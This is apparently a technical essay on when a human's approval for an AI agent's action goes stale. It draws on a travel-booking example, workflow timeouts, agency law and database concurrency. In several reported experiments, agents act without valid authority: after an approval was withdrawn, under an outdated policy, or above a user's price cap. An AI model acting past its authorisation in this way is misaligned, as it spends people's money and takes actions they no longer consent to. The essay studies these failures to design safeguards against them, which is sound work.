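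This reasoning is sound when the reading can move by at most a known amount *b* per step. It then can't move more than *Kb* in *K* steps, so the approval is safe as long as *Kb* is no greater than the distance to the limit. But the shield uses the average movement instead of the maximum. It would have accepted the approval in the example even though a sudden jump of 5 points would take the network from 6% to 11%. The horizon is therefore a heuristic, and the researchers don't present it as a safety guarantee.

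They tested the shield against versions that used only half of the calculation. The table gives the percentage of approvals that had expired after eight steps:

| Rule | DeltaIoT | SimTune | mRUBiS | Switch | SimDex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 24.0 | 24.7 | 13.8 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Volatility only | 23.9 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Distance only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Full shield | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

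The full shield reduced expiry to between 0 and 1.8%. The comparison used 30 matched runs per simulator and method, or 60 for SimDex, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Distance alone eliminated expired approvals in every simulator, while volatility alone had little effect in three of them.

A rule can reach zero in this table by refusing nearly everything, so the better result for the distance-only version doesn't show that it is better than the full shield. The researchers checked how protection affected the controlled system's performance only for DeltaIoT. The system scored −960 both with no protection and with the full shield, −1050 with distance alone, and −1200 with a fixed deadline that ignored the state of the network (less negative is better). In that simulator, at least, the shield removed the stale approvals without hurting performance. For the other four, the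 published scores don't show how much of the improvement came from blocking actions that would have been fine.

The poor result for the fixed deadline is weaker evidence than it looks. Every approval in that comparison was eight steps old when the system used it, so a fixed deadline had to accept or reject them all. The drop in the score suggests it rejected them all. In a real queue, some people answer in minutes and others in days, so a fixed deadline would at least separate fresh approvals from old ones.

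The results also don't carry over directly to human approvers. In the main test, the approvals came from the reference checker, which was right by definition at the moment of the check, but a person can misread a question or consider things that no checker measures. The researchers didn't run the shield on approvals from a language model either.

The idea can still help with the fare if the user has approved a range. With a ceiling of £450, a current fare of £420 and an average movement of £2 an hour, the horizon would be 15 hours. If the user approved exactly £420, the distance is zero and the shield would not act. Airline prices may also jump instead of drifting, and an hourly average hides the jumps. A meeting date has no distance to a limit, since the meeting has either moved or not. A designer could use the horizon to set an expiry for the price and the rate formula to set one for the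 meeting, and the booking approval would end at whichever came first.

### Approval time limits in workflow products

Companies that sell workflow software set time limits for human approvals that are much longer than the hours or minutes in the examples above. Four widely used products show the range. GitHub Actions, Azure DevOps and AWS CodePipeline run the steps that test and release software, and Power Automate runs office processes such as approving a purchase. The figures for GitHub come from its list of limits, those for Azure DevOps from Microsoft's *Define approvals and checks*, and those for CodePipeline from the quotas published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. For Power Automate, *Power Automate's 30-Day Run Limit* (Jones, 2026) quotes the limits that Microsoft listed in August 2026.

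| Product | How long a request can wait | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 days, within a 35-day limit on the whole run | GitHub cancels the job or the run |
| Azure DevOps | A period that the administrator sets | Azure skips that stage of the release |
| AWS CodePipeline | 7 days by default, adjustable from 5 minutes to 60 days | The approval step fails and the release stops |
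| Power Automate | 30 days from the start of the run | The pending approval times out |

None of the four treats silence as approval. According to AWS's guide, *Add a manual approval action to a stage*, an unanswered request has the same result as a failed action. In an older version of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the job failed, while the current limits generally lead to cancellation. Codefresh, another release tool, is more permissive. It pauses for seven days by default, but its *Approval step* documentation also describes a timeout that ends in automatic approval or rejection.

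If these limits were meant to keep approvals in line with the facts, the facts would have to change very slowly. With λ = 0.02 per hour, an approval has a 3.5% chance of still being valid after seven days and less than a one-in-a-million chance after 30. If the loss is £200 and asking costs £4, a 30-day expiry would be right only if an invalidating change occurred about once every four years, and a seven-day expiry only if one occurred roughly once a year.

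The vendors' own explanations suggest that these limits have a different purpose, which is to clear out abandoned jobs before too many build up or their logs are deleted. A Microsoft support article gives the actual cut-off for a Power Automate approval as 29.5 days and attributes it to the limit on how long a run can last. Microsoft keeps the history of each run for around 30 days, so a later failure would be hard to trace. Harness, another release tool, had a limit of just under 18 days on one type of approval when a customer asked for 90. Rohan Gupta replied for the company that 90 days was impossible "due to stability reasons", because it would leave too many releases queued on the system.

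The way Power Automate counts time has the same origin. According to Jones, the 30 days start with the run and don't restart when the process reaches a later approval. If a purchase spends 25 days with one manager, the next has five days to answer, even if someone updated the price that morning. Jones advises against using the 30-day maximum as a business deadline and suggests that a purchase approval might expire after seven days. That is more sensible for an office process, but it is still based on how long people may take to reply rather than how quickly the purchase goes out of date.

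CircleCI, which also runs software releases, accepts approvals even after the files a job needs have expired. According to CircleCI's *Understanding Approval Jobs*, a person can approve a waiting job for up to 90 days, but the saved workspace, which holds files from earlier steps, expires after 15. If someone approves on day 60, any later job that needs those files will fail. That failure is at least visible, whereas an old approval given to the travel agent would produce a successful booking on the wrong day.

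Long limits are less dangerous for software releases than for fares. A release tool usually locks the code version before it asks, so the approved code stays the same while the request waits. The systems around it can still change if, for example, another team alters the database or a fault appears in the live service.

A system can wait longer for an answer without making the approval valid for longer, but the two are easy to confuse. Microsoft's 2019 release note *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service* describes a way to accept answers after the 30-day limit. One automated process sends the request and stores it in a database, and another acts on the response whenever it arrives. This accommodates slow approvers, but it also removes the only limit on how old the facts behind a request can be when the system acts on the response. A designer who copies this method for an agent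 has to add an expiry to the stored record.

Azure DevOps has separate settings for waiting time and validity, but only for automated checks. Microsoft's *Updates to Approvals and Checks* (2023) explains that "Timeout" sets how long the system waits for a positive decision, and "Time between evaluations" sets how long a decision remains valid. In one of Microsoft's examples, a check passes at minute 7 and its result is valid for seven minutes. Another required check hasn't passed by minute 14, so Azure runs the first one again. When an automated check accompanies a human approval, Azure can repeat the check every five minutes until the person responds, so its result is at most about five minutes old when the approval arrives.

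Azure also has an expiry tied to a known event. An administrator can restrict releases to business hours. If a release has passed that check but hasn't started by closing time, Azure withdraws the pass and checks again the next day. An approval that expires at the midnight price reset works the same way.

Human approvals in Azure don't expire like this, because the system treats them as final. The approver can even delay when an approval takes effect, for example to release the software during a quiet period in the evening. GitHub's limit also covers only the wait for an answer. The current edition of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains that an approved job goes ahead once any other protection rules have passed. Those rules can include a timer that delays the job further.

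An Azure administrator can therefore accidentally recreate the weekend gap. If a release needs both a person's approval and an open business-hours window, someone can approve it on Friday evening. Azure will then start it on Monday morning, using a fresh business-hours check but Friday's approval.

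## Deciding which changes cancel an approval

The expiry formula counted "invalidating" changes without defining them. A *material change* is a change in the facts large enough to cancel an approval. Let *R* be the set of circumstances in which an approval still permits the action, so that the approval ends when the facts move outside *R*. A designer can define *R* in three ways:

- *Exact match*: *R* contains only the recorded facts, so any difference cancels the approval.
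- *Tolerance*: *R* contains everything within stated limits, such as a fare of up to £450.
- *Same answer*: *R* contains all the circumstances in which this person would still say yes.

To compare them, suppose the tolerance rule allows a fare of up to £450 and lets the meeting move by up to 30 minutes on the same day. Suppose also that the user, A. Shah, would pay up to £500 to see this client.

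| Change since Friday | Exact match | Tolerance | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats left fall from nine to eight | Cancels | Stands | Stands |
| Fare rises to £435 | Cancels | Stands | Stands |
| Meeting moves from 14:00 to 14:20 | Cancels | Stands | Stands |
| Fare rises to £480 | Cancels | Cancels | Stands |
| Client emails to suggest a video call instead | Stands | Stands | Cancels |
| Fare rises to £515 and meeting moves to Friday | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |

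The tests agree only on the last row, which is the original story. Exact match cancels the approval over trivia, and the tolerance rule blocks a £480 booking that Shah would have wanted. In both cases, she only has to answer an extra question. The mistake in the video call case is more serious. The fare and the calendar entry haven't changed, so both exact match and tolerance would let the agent buy a useless ticket. Exact match checks only the details somebody thought to record, so it can miss important changes even though it looks like the most cautious test.

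A tolerance is an advance estimate of what the person would accept. If Shah saw the £450 ceiling when she said yes, it is part of her approval. But if a designer set it for all users without showing it to her, the agent may spend £30 she never agreed to.

The limits also have to be measured from the facts recorded at approval rather than from the last check. Suppose the rule allows a rise of £20, and a £420 fare goes up by £15 three times. If the software compares each fare with the previous reading, every rise passes and the agent pays £465.

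### Which changes a controller should react to

Bhadane and colleagues' controller, the part of the system that permits or holds each action, uses a selective version of exact match. When the controller permits an action, it stores every input to that decision with its value and version. A later event cancels the permission only if it changes one of those inputs.

In the insurance example from earlier, the agent has approved a payout of $4,800, under the $5,000 limit, when the revised estimate of $7,200 enters the log. Because the amount was an input to the decision, the controller marks the decision as stale and applies the rules again. It holds the payment and sends the claim to a senior reviewer. When the review arrives, the controller checks all the requirements again before permitting anything.

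The stored inputs cover evidence, policy and authority as well as facts. In another example, a junior underwriter approves $8.2 million of coverage for a commercial property. The controller rejects the approval because a property of this value needs a senior underwriter, even though the software lets the junior one approve it. A senior underwriter then reviews three exceptions to the company's guidelines and approves the coverage. Before it takes effect, an inspector reports a fourth exception. The controller withdraws its permission because this is new evidence, regardless of how serious the exception is. A new version of the underwriting rules would have the same effect if it applied to this case.

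The controller doesn't reinstate a permission when an old value returns. If the fare rose to £515 and fell back to £420, the agent would need a new decision. That seems too strict for a fare, since Shah would get what she agreed to. The rule makes more sense when somebody chose to make the temporary change. A manager who suspends Shah's spending rights and later restores them may not want the purchases she approved earlier to go ahead.

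The researchers planted failures in 27 of the 42 scripted cases described earlier. In 15 of those 27, a valid approval later became invalid, and the controller identified all 15. It held 14 of the actions in time, but the other was already under way when the facts changed and had to be reversed. Only five of the 15 cases had no problem more specific than stale facts. Three involved the approver's authority, three involved which version of a rule applied, two involved missing evidence, one involved an unsupported assessment and one involved an outright prohibition. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't show how common each problem is, but it shows how much a check of amounts and dates alone could miss.

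The researchers also tested a version that treated any change to the case as relevant. It found the same 15 stale approvals but made 23 repeat decisions, compared with 19 for the selective version. The difference grew in five further cases, where the researchers added 10 to 20 irrelevant events after each approval. The less selective version made 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five approvals needlessly, while the selective one did neither. Even the selective version held one clean case unnecessarily, because the amount had changed but was still within the approver's limit. A tolerance for changes in the amount would have let the case through.

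Selecting the inputs creates a new risk, because a change in any fact the designer leaves off the list won't cancel the approval. Bhadane and colleagues wrote their lists by hand and recommend a wider list, or a human review, when the dependencies are uncertain. *Matoi* (2026), which examines when an earlier analysis of an agent's action still applies, describes a change that is easy to miss. A customer-support operation issues a refund, retrieves a document and starts a notification routine. A configuration update then adds a data export to the operation but keeps its name, so a system that compared only names would apply the old approval to the export.

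Applying the current rules just before payment would also catch the $7,200 claim, and Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their controller with a system that does this. The stored inputs matter more for smaller changes. If the revised estimate were $4,950, the payment would still satisfy the $5,000 rule, but the recorded decision would be for $4,800.

### When the person would no longer agree

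The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others (their *principals*), includes a version of the same-answer test. It appears in § 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American law. Under that section, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that "the principal no longer would assent" to the action. Under § 2.01, authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes when it acts, so an earlier yes isn't enough by itself. A human travel agent who hears that the meeting has moved can't rely on an approval given for the old date, even if nobody has told her to stop.

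The legal test depends on what the agent should reasonably conclude, even if the principal thinks something else. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* reprints, takes into account circumstances of which the agent "has notice". If Shah privately loses interest in the trip, the agent still has authority. For software, notice depends on which sources the designer connects. A program with no access to the calendar never has notice that a meeting has moved, but a designer shouldn't be able to excuse a bad booking by leaving the calendar disconnected. The validity conditions set a minimum that the program must look up. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so here it is a model for design rather than law that binds the program.

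The Restatement also suggests a lower threshold for informing the user. Under § 8.06, an agent who wants the principal's consent to otherwise disloyal conduct, such as selling the principal the agent's own property, must disclose facts that would "reasonably affect the principal's judgment". A fact can affect a judgment without reversing it. If the airline stops including a cabin bag, Shah would probably still fly but would want to know before she packs.

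Contract law gives less protection to people who make offers. An offer without a deadline generally lapses after a reasonable time, which is shorter when prices move quickly. Changed circumstances can end an offer sooner, but the Supreme Court of New Zealand ruled in *Nielsen v Dysart Timbers Limited* (2009) that this happens automatically only if the change is fundamental. On a Thursday, while waiting for permission to appeal, Nielsen offered to settle a dispute and left the offer open until Monday. He got permission later that day, which strengthened his position, but Dysart accepted the offer about 40 minutes later, before he had withdrawn it. The court held him to it. Commentary excerpted on the legal database vLex's page *Dysart Timbers Ltd v Nielsen* contrasts this with a stricter rule, under which an offer lapses unless its subject is still in the same condition as when the offer was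 made.

Nielsen probably would not have made the same offer an hour later, so the same-answer test would have cancelled it. The higher bar suits a negotiation, where each side looks after its own interests. Shah's agent is supposed to look after her interests, so § 3.09 is the better model for her approval.

### Using predictions only to hold back

The same-answer test requires the agent to predict what Shah would say, but the designer made it ask her so that it wouldn't rely on such predictions. If the agent could predict her answer well enough to decide that her approval still held after the meeting moved, it could have acted on Friday without asking her.

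One reply is to let the agent use its predictions to withhold an action, but never to extend an approval. The agent may act only if the facts are within the recorded limits and it has no good reason to think Shah would now refuse. The email about the video call would therefore stop the booking, even though every recorded condition still holds. A fare of £515 would also stop it, even if the agent were sure she would pay.

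Suppose the agent's predictions are right nine times out of ten, and Shah would now refuse ten out of 100 purchases whose approvals still meet their recorded conditions. If the agent acts on all 100 approvals, it makes ten unwanted purchases. If it stops to ask whenever it predicts a refusal, it makes one unwanted purchase and asks nine needless questions.

Suppose the conditions on 100 of Shah's approvals have failed, but she would still accept 40 of the purchases. If the agent went ahead whenever it predicted a yes, it would avoid 36 needless questions but make six purchases she didn't want. It would make all 42 without her approval, including the 36 she would have accepted. A designer who thinks avoiding those questions is worth the risk can ask her to approve a wider range in advance.

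Waiting can also do harm, because the fare may rise or the last seat may go. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, part of a set of model rules for international contracts, includes an exception that lets an agent whose authority has ended do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal's interests. In the official example, an agent who has bought perishable goods and then learns that the principal has died may resell the goods or put them in a suitable warehouse. The travel agent could similarly place a free, cancellable hold on a seat while it asks again, provided the designer has defined which protective steps it may take. Buying a non-refundable ticket to avoid a price rise would go beyond the exception.

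### Approval after the purchase

The agent could also avoid predicting Shah's answer by buying the ticket and asking her afterwards. The law allows a principal to *ratify* an unauthorised act, which then has the same legal effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. In *Ratification*, DeMott compares this power to an option that the principal can exercise after seeing how the market has moved. Suppose the agent buys at £515 without permission. Shah will probably approve the purchase if the fare then rises to £700, and probably won't if it falls to £300. Her answer depends on later prices, so a designer shouldn't treat it as evidence that the agent was right to buy.

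Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction for American federal courts, requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". A message that reads "Your trip is booked, OK?" would not meet that standard if it left out the higher fare and the new meeting date.

Ratification can also come too late. According to DeMott, the Restatement makes ratification ineffective if a change in circumstances means it would unfairly harm the other party's rights. The other party may also withdraw before ratification, although English law doesn't allow this. Under the UNIDROIT rules, the other party can set a reasonable deadline for ratification. It can also refuse to be bound if it didn't know, and had no reason to know, that the agent lacked authority, so that the principal isn't the only one who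 can speculate on prices.

Using the ticket doesn't necessarily mean that Shah approves of what the agent did. In American law, a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss doesn't release the agent from liability. Shah may fly on an unauthorised, non-refundable ticket because the money is already spent, so the software shouldn't log the flight as approval.

### Changes that leave the fare and the meeting as they were

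**The approver loses permission or withdraws the approval.** Checks on the fare and the calendar would still pass. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawal with coding agents that fixed a bug and then published the result. After each agent had read its approval, the experimenter revoked it without telling the agent. One version of the release service checked only the state of the code, and it accepted the agent's release to the live system in all 12 runs with the three strongest models.

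Telling models about a change greatly reduced how often they acted without valid authority. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro gave five models office-style tasks and then withdrew an approval or changed something it depended on. The instructions allowed an action only while the approval and its conditions still held. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without valid authority, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice, the figures fell to one and zero. Qwen, a much smaller model, fell only from 26 to 15, and in 12 of those 15 runs it had submitted its action before a notice could reach it. A capable model can hold back when it is told about a change, but a designer shouldn't rely on it to check for one.

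A change of role needs more judgment than a withdrawal. If Shah moves to another department on Monday afternoon, the company may still want somebody at the meeting, so the agent should ask whoever now controls the budget. If her manager has blocked the purchase, the agent should cancel it.

**The policy changes.** *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tests permissions in groups of cooperating agents. When agents acted on a saved copy of an old policy, they broke the current policy in 120 of 240 evaluations. When they reread the policy and made a new proposal, they carried out every permitted action and made one wrong change. Adding a check of the policy version blocked wrong changes but could also hold up permitted actions.

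Sometimes an older policy applies instead of the newest one. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for business agents, gives the example of an insurance policy that may still cover an incident from before it expired. If Shah's company lowers its travel limit for trips booked after 1 November, her October approval should stand. The software therefore needs each rule's scope and effective dates as well as its version number.

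**The agent revises its own plan.** Suppose that on Saturday the agent finds no convenient flight home after the meeting and adds a hotel night for £140. The outward flight still matches the record, but Shah agreed to a day trip, and it is now an overnight stay that costs more. The agent can't claim it didn't know about the change, because it made the change itself. The designer should link each approval only to the parts of the plan that affect the plan's cost or purpose. Otherwise, rewording a step could send Shah another question.

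**Somebody else has already done the task.** A colleague's agent may have bought Shah a train ticket over the weekend. A one-use approval doesn't prevent the duplicate, because the other purchase used a different approval or none. *ADF-EA* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' work, has a rule that rejects a repeated request if the earlier one has finished and its results are still in place. If somebody has since cancelled the train ticket, Shah still needs the flight. The rule also allows deliberate repeats, such as the second of two agreed payments.

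### Responses to each type of change

When several changes happen at once, the agent should choose the most restrictive response that applies, as Bhadane and colleagues' controller does. "Cancel" means the agent drops the action and tells the user why.

| Type of change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded fact that isn't a validity condition | Seats left fall from nine to eight | Continue |
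| A value within the range the user approved | The fare is £435 and the approved ceiling is £450 | Continue |
| A new fact the user would want to know but that wouldn't change the answer | The fare no longer includes a cabin bag | Continue and tell the user |
| A new policy that doesn't apply to this action | A lower travel limit starts in November | Continue |
| A value outside the approved range | The fare is £515 | Ask again |
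| A failed condition that leaves the task worth doing | The meeting moves to Friday | Ask again, with a new proposal |
| Evidence that the user would now refuse | The client suggests a video call | Ask again |
| A revised plan that alters the cost or purpose | The day trip now needs a hotel | Ask again |
| A change in the approver's role | Shah moves to another department | Ask the person who now has authority |
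| A policy that requires a more senior approver | Flights over £400 now need a director | Ask the director |
| A policy that forbids the action | The company bans travel for this project | Cancel |
| A withdrawn approval | Shah or her manager says not to book | Cancel |
| A task that is already done | Shah has a train ticket for the same trip | Cancel |
| A purpose that no longer exists | The client calls off the meeting | Cancel |

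## Checking again at the moment of action

Whether the travel software should continue, ask again or cancel depends on what has changed by 09:01 on Monday. The simplest way to find out is a *recheck*, in which the software looks up the fare and the calendar again just before buying the ticket and compares them with the validity conditions in the approval record. Designers may have to build this step themselves. Santos-Grueiro found that neither LangChain's approval component nor the OpenHands kit rereads outside facts when an approved tool runs.

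A recheck followed by a separate purchase still leaves a gap. Suppose the software confirms the £420 fare at 09:01:00 and sends the order at 09:01:02. The airline can raise the price in those two seconds. With the earlier rate of λ = 0.02 per hour, the chance of an invalidating change in that time is about 1 in 90,000. Most travel departments could accept that risk, but the formula assumes that changes happen at random, and in practice they can cluster around the moment when agents act. If a dozen agents start work at 09:00 on Monday and try to buy the same cheap seats, each is most likely to lose a seat during those two seconds.

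*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a recheck before a write prevents unsafe changes to a database. The researchers defined 16 PostgreSQL operations, such as deleting a file or granting somebody a role, and had other programs change the data before the write. When those programs ran at their own pace, at most 0.2% of attempts were unsafe with a recheck, while 66% were unsafe without one in one busy setting. But when the researchers forced each change to happen between the recheck and the write, the recheck stopped none of the harmful ones.

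### Making the check part of the write

A database can close the gap by comparing and writing in one atomic operation. Take the earlier example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits, with two agents that each want to transfer 1:

1. The software for each agent reads the budget record, which shows 9 credits spent and has version number 12.
2. The first agent's software asks the database to set the spending to 10 and the version to 13, on condition that the version is still 12.
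3. The database finds version 12 and makes the change. No other program can alter the record between the comparison and the write.
4. The second agent's software sends the same request. The database finds version 13, changes nothing and reports that no record matched.
5. The second agent's software reads the record again, finds no credit left and stops.

In SQL, the language of most databases, the request in step 2 is a single instruction:

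`UPDATE budget SET spent = 10, version = 13 WHERE team = 'sales' AND version = 12`

The transfer must be part of the same transaction or wait until the database has reserved the credit. Programmers call this method *optimistic concurrency control* because each program proceeds as if nothing will interfere and checks for conflicts when it writes.

Web services can offer the same protection through HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with servers. The server sends a record with a version label, called an ETag, and the client returns that label in an If-Match header with its change. If the label no longer matches, the server rejects the change with the error "412 Precondition Failed". The header only helps if the server compares the labels and writes the change as one operation. Otherwise, the record could change between the comparison and the write.

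A version number picks up every change to a record, including harmless ones. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent wants to release a set of data that has passed its quality check. A routine audit update raises the version from 17 to 18, and so would a failed quality check, but only the failure is a reason to stop. The alternative is to write the conditions themselves into the update, so that the database releases the data only if the quality check still reads "passed" and nobody has released the data already. With changes forced into the gap, each method faced 1,600 harmful changes and 1,600 harmless ones:

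| Method | Harmful changes that got through | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck, then a separate write | All | None |
| Write only if nothing in the database has changed | None | All |
| Write only if the record has the same version | None | 80% |
| Write only if the stated conditions hold | None | None |

The conditions in the last row covered every harmful change in the test, which is why the row looks ideal. When the researchers tried five hazards that the conditions left out, with 20 trials each, all 100 unsafe writes went through. In one hazard, an approval expired after the agent had read the record, so the conditions of the write should include that the approval has not expired. A version check caught that hazard and two others but missed two in which the change was in a different table. A designer who doubts that the list of conditions is complete could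 use the version check and accept more repeated questions.

The software also has to store the version number itself, because a language model may not copy it correctly. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had received in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes that wrong number matched the record's current version, so the check passed when it should have failed. This made 14.7% of the model's decisions unsafe. For models that copied the number correctly, the rate was at most 1.1%. When the software used the number it had read itself, no unsafe writes got through.

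A check that runs when an agent writes data can't protect a step that writes nothing. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes sessions in which one agent read a support ticket and passed its conclusions to others, while the agent that had filed the ticket went on to revise it. The first agent never wrote to the database, so the database never checked whether the ticket it had read was still current. The travel agent's question to A. Shah is a similar step, so the version numbers have to stay with the question until the purchase.

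If the airline accepts an expected price, the travel software can send a conditional order that tells the airline to sell the seat for £420 or refuse. But the airline can't check the meeting date in the company's calendar. Zheng and colleagues tried a similar arrangement, in which one service confirmed the agent's permission and a separate database made the change. When somebody revoked the permission between the two steps, the change still went through. The travel software should therefore check the calendar immediately before it sends the conditional order, although the meeting could still move between the check and the purchase.

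### Holding the fare while the user decides

A conditional order prevents a purchase at £515, but to get Shah the £420 seat, the agent needs to stop the fare from changing while she decides. One way is a *lock*, which keeps other programs from changing something until the holder releases it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* recommends taking a lock before the agent reads anything and dropping the operation if the lock isn't available. This suits work where wasted language model calls are a bigger problem than the occasional missed task.

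Databases hold locks for fractions of a second, but a lock on a seat could last all weekend, and if the agent crashed on Saturday nobody else could buy it. A *lease* is a lock that ends by itself at a set time. A reserved fare is a lease, and if the airline offers one that lasts long enough, the booking could go like this:

1. At 17:00 on Friday, the agent reserves the seat at £420 until noon on Monday and receives a reference number.
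2. The agent asks Shah whether to buy, and the question shows when the reservation ends. The approval expires no later than that.
3. Shah says yes at 09:00 on Monday.
4. The software checks the calendar and sends the order with the reference number.
5. The airline confirms that the reservation is still live and sells the seat at £420, in one operation. After noon it would refuse.

In the original story, the software would stop at step 4 and release the seat because the meeting has moved. The reservation protects only what the airline controls, which doesn't include the meeting.

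The airline has to enforce the deadline. If the agent's software checks its own clock at 11:59:59 and the order arrives at 12:00:01, the software has repeated the original error, except that the lease is out of date instead of the price. Leases also keep seats from other customers. An agent that reserves a seat for every question it asks will hold many seats for trips that nobody approves, so a designer should limit how many it can hold at once and have it release each one as soon as the user says no.

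### When the service offers neither

Many of the services that agents use accept no conditions and offer no reservations. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested what can be done on the agent's side alone. They collected 66 realistic tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work, each of which needed at least two tool calls. By hand, they identified 56 in which an early call read a fact and a later call relied on it, so that a change in between could spoil the result. They then tried three defences:

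- **Prompt rewriting.** A language model rewords the user's request so that the agent is less likely to plan a check with a delayed action after it.
- **State monitoring.** GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions in advance and marks pairs of tools that could form a check and a use. A monitor stops the agent when it is about to complete such a pair, and alerts the user.
- **Fused tools.** The software combines a marked pair into one tool, so that the model no longer stops to think between the two calls.

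With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained the fault fell from 12% to 8%. Out of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, which could easily be due to chance.

The remainder is large because each defence addressed few of the cases. Rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests already specified what the agent should do. The monitor found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. It used the tools' descriptions but not the user's request, and so missed most of the cases that the researchers had found by hand. Only pairs on the monitor's list were fused, so the pairs it missed ran as before. Fusing cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, but the two calls still ran one after the other, and nothing prevented the outside service from changing in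 between.

The fall is also hard to interpret because Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable when only 12% of the executed runs were. Fusing is further limited for deferred decisions because a single operation can't span Shah's weekend. A fused tool would have to start after she answers and combine the recheck with the purchase.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two on this type of fault. He groups it with other failures in which an authorisation is "checked once and trusted forever". The second paper is *Atomicity for Agents*, which Rashidi presents as a follow-on to *Mind the Gap* for agents that operate a web browser.

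That study tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 while the agent was deciding and $700 by the time it clicked, and all ten agents went ahead. Three of the ten coped when a page's layout shifted, because they identified a button by its place in the page's code. The others clicked at a position on the screen and could hit whatever had appeared there. No agent coped with changed prices or expired codes.

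The researchers then added a recheck to one of the agents. While the model decides, a monitor records changes to the page. If it has recorded any before the agent clicks, the software cancels the click and tells the user. The fault had occurred in all 14 cases without the recheck and occurred in none with it, over ten runs of each. The recheck added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A written instruction to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which isn't surprising, since an instruction doesn't show the model the updated page.

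About 0.13 seconds still passed between the last check and the click. In a stress test that aimed page changes at this gap, the fault occurred in two of 1,000 trials under one timing method and three of 1,000 under another. The web has no general way for an outside program to check a page and act on it in one operation. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes that browsers accept a click together with a precondition, or briefly freeze the relevant part of the page. Until they do, a recheck that reacts to every change will also stop the agent for harmless ones, such as a new advertisement.

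A designer can still reduce the damage with a service like this. The software can recheck as late as possible and include any limit the service accepts, such as a maximum price. It can choose a refundable fare, compare the confirmation with the approval immediately, and cancel if they differ. If the purchase is costly and final, the agent can fill in the order and leave Shah to submit it, since he will see the current price on the payment page.

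### Using the latest facts before committing

The time an agent takes to respond matters, but so does whether the task changes in the meantime. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested agents that click and type on a screen under three conditions. In *Paused*, nothing relevant changes until the agent acts. In *Replay*, the agent sees the screen changing, but an answer that was right at the start still counts as right. In *Live*, the task itself changes, and the action has to be right when the application receives it.

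On two tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live, although it met the deadline every time. In one, it had to click a moving balloon but clicked where the balloon had been. In the other, it had to follow a trading signal that switched from buy to sell while it was deciding. Neither a faster deadline check nor a test under Paused conditions would have caught these failures.

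The researchers then let the software replace the position of the click with the balloon's latest position just before committing, which is the point after which it can no longer change the action. They kept the model call and the time of the click the same. At speeds of 4 pixels per second and above, success rose from 0% to 100%. They also compared this with running the model again on a newer picture of the screen. Each figure is the number of successes in 100 trials:

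| What the balloon does | Keep the original click | Run the model again | Update the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Moves at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |

Running the model again worked only when the balloon then stayed still. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the rerun turned a success into a failure, because the second decision took so long that the balloon had moved away again. Asking a person has the same weakness if they are slow to answer, which is another reason to ask for approval of a range.

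If the latest fare is within the approved range, the software can safely order at that fare, as the balloon test suggests. If the meeting moves, updating a detail isn't enough because the decision itself has become wrong. Chen and Wang found this with the trading signal, where the agent needed a new decision rather than a new position. Updating also can't help with a change that comes after the software has committed, so the order still needs a condition that the airline enforces. The perfect scores show what fresh information can do under good conditions, not what to expect in an office. The experiments used simple screens and update rules written for each task, and a second model reached only 69% on the balloon.

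### What to do when the recheck fails

The software must not act if a validity condition has failed or a check is unresolved. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates "hold", meaning that a required condition is unresolved, from "escalate", meaning that somebody else has to decide. In either case, the agent may act only if a later decision permits it and the checks at the moment of action also pass.

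The software should keep Shah's first answer on record, marked as no longer valid, so that it can show her what has changed. But the old answer must not permit any action. As *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out, a log entry only describes a past event, so the software has to check the approval record itself against the pending action.

The agent also needs to know why the software refused. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in cases where a harmful change had blocked an action and no retry could be safe. The models retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried in 26.6% when the data was current, in 5.2% when they were also told that a condition had failed, and in 1.6% when they were told which condition it was and its current value. The database would have blocked the retries anyway,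 but each one wastes time and may lead to another question for the user.

A person needs the same information. Suppose the meeting is now on Friday 16 October, and the 08:10 flight that day also costs £515. The agent could send this:

> **Edinburgh trip: flight not booked**
>
> Two things have changed since Friday's question:
>
> - Meeting: Thursday 15 October → Friday 16 October, still at 14:00
> - Fare: £420 → £515
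>
> Book the 08:10 flight on Friday 16 October instead, for £515? The ticket is non-refundable.
>
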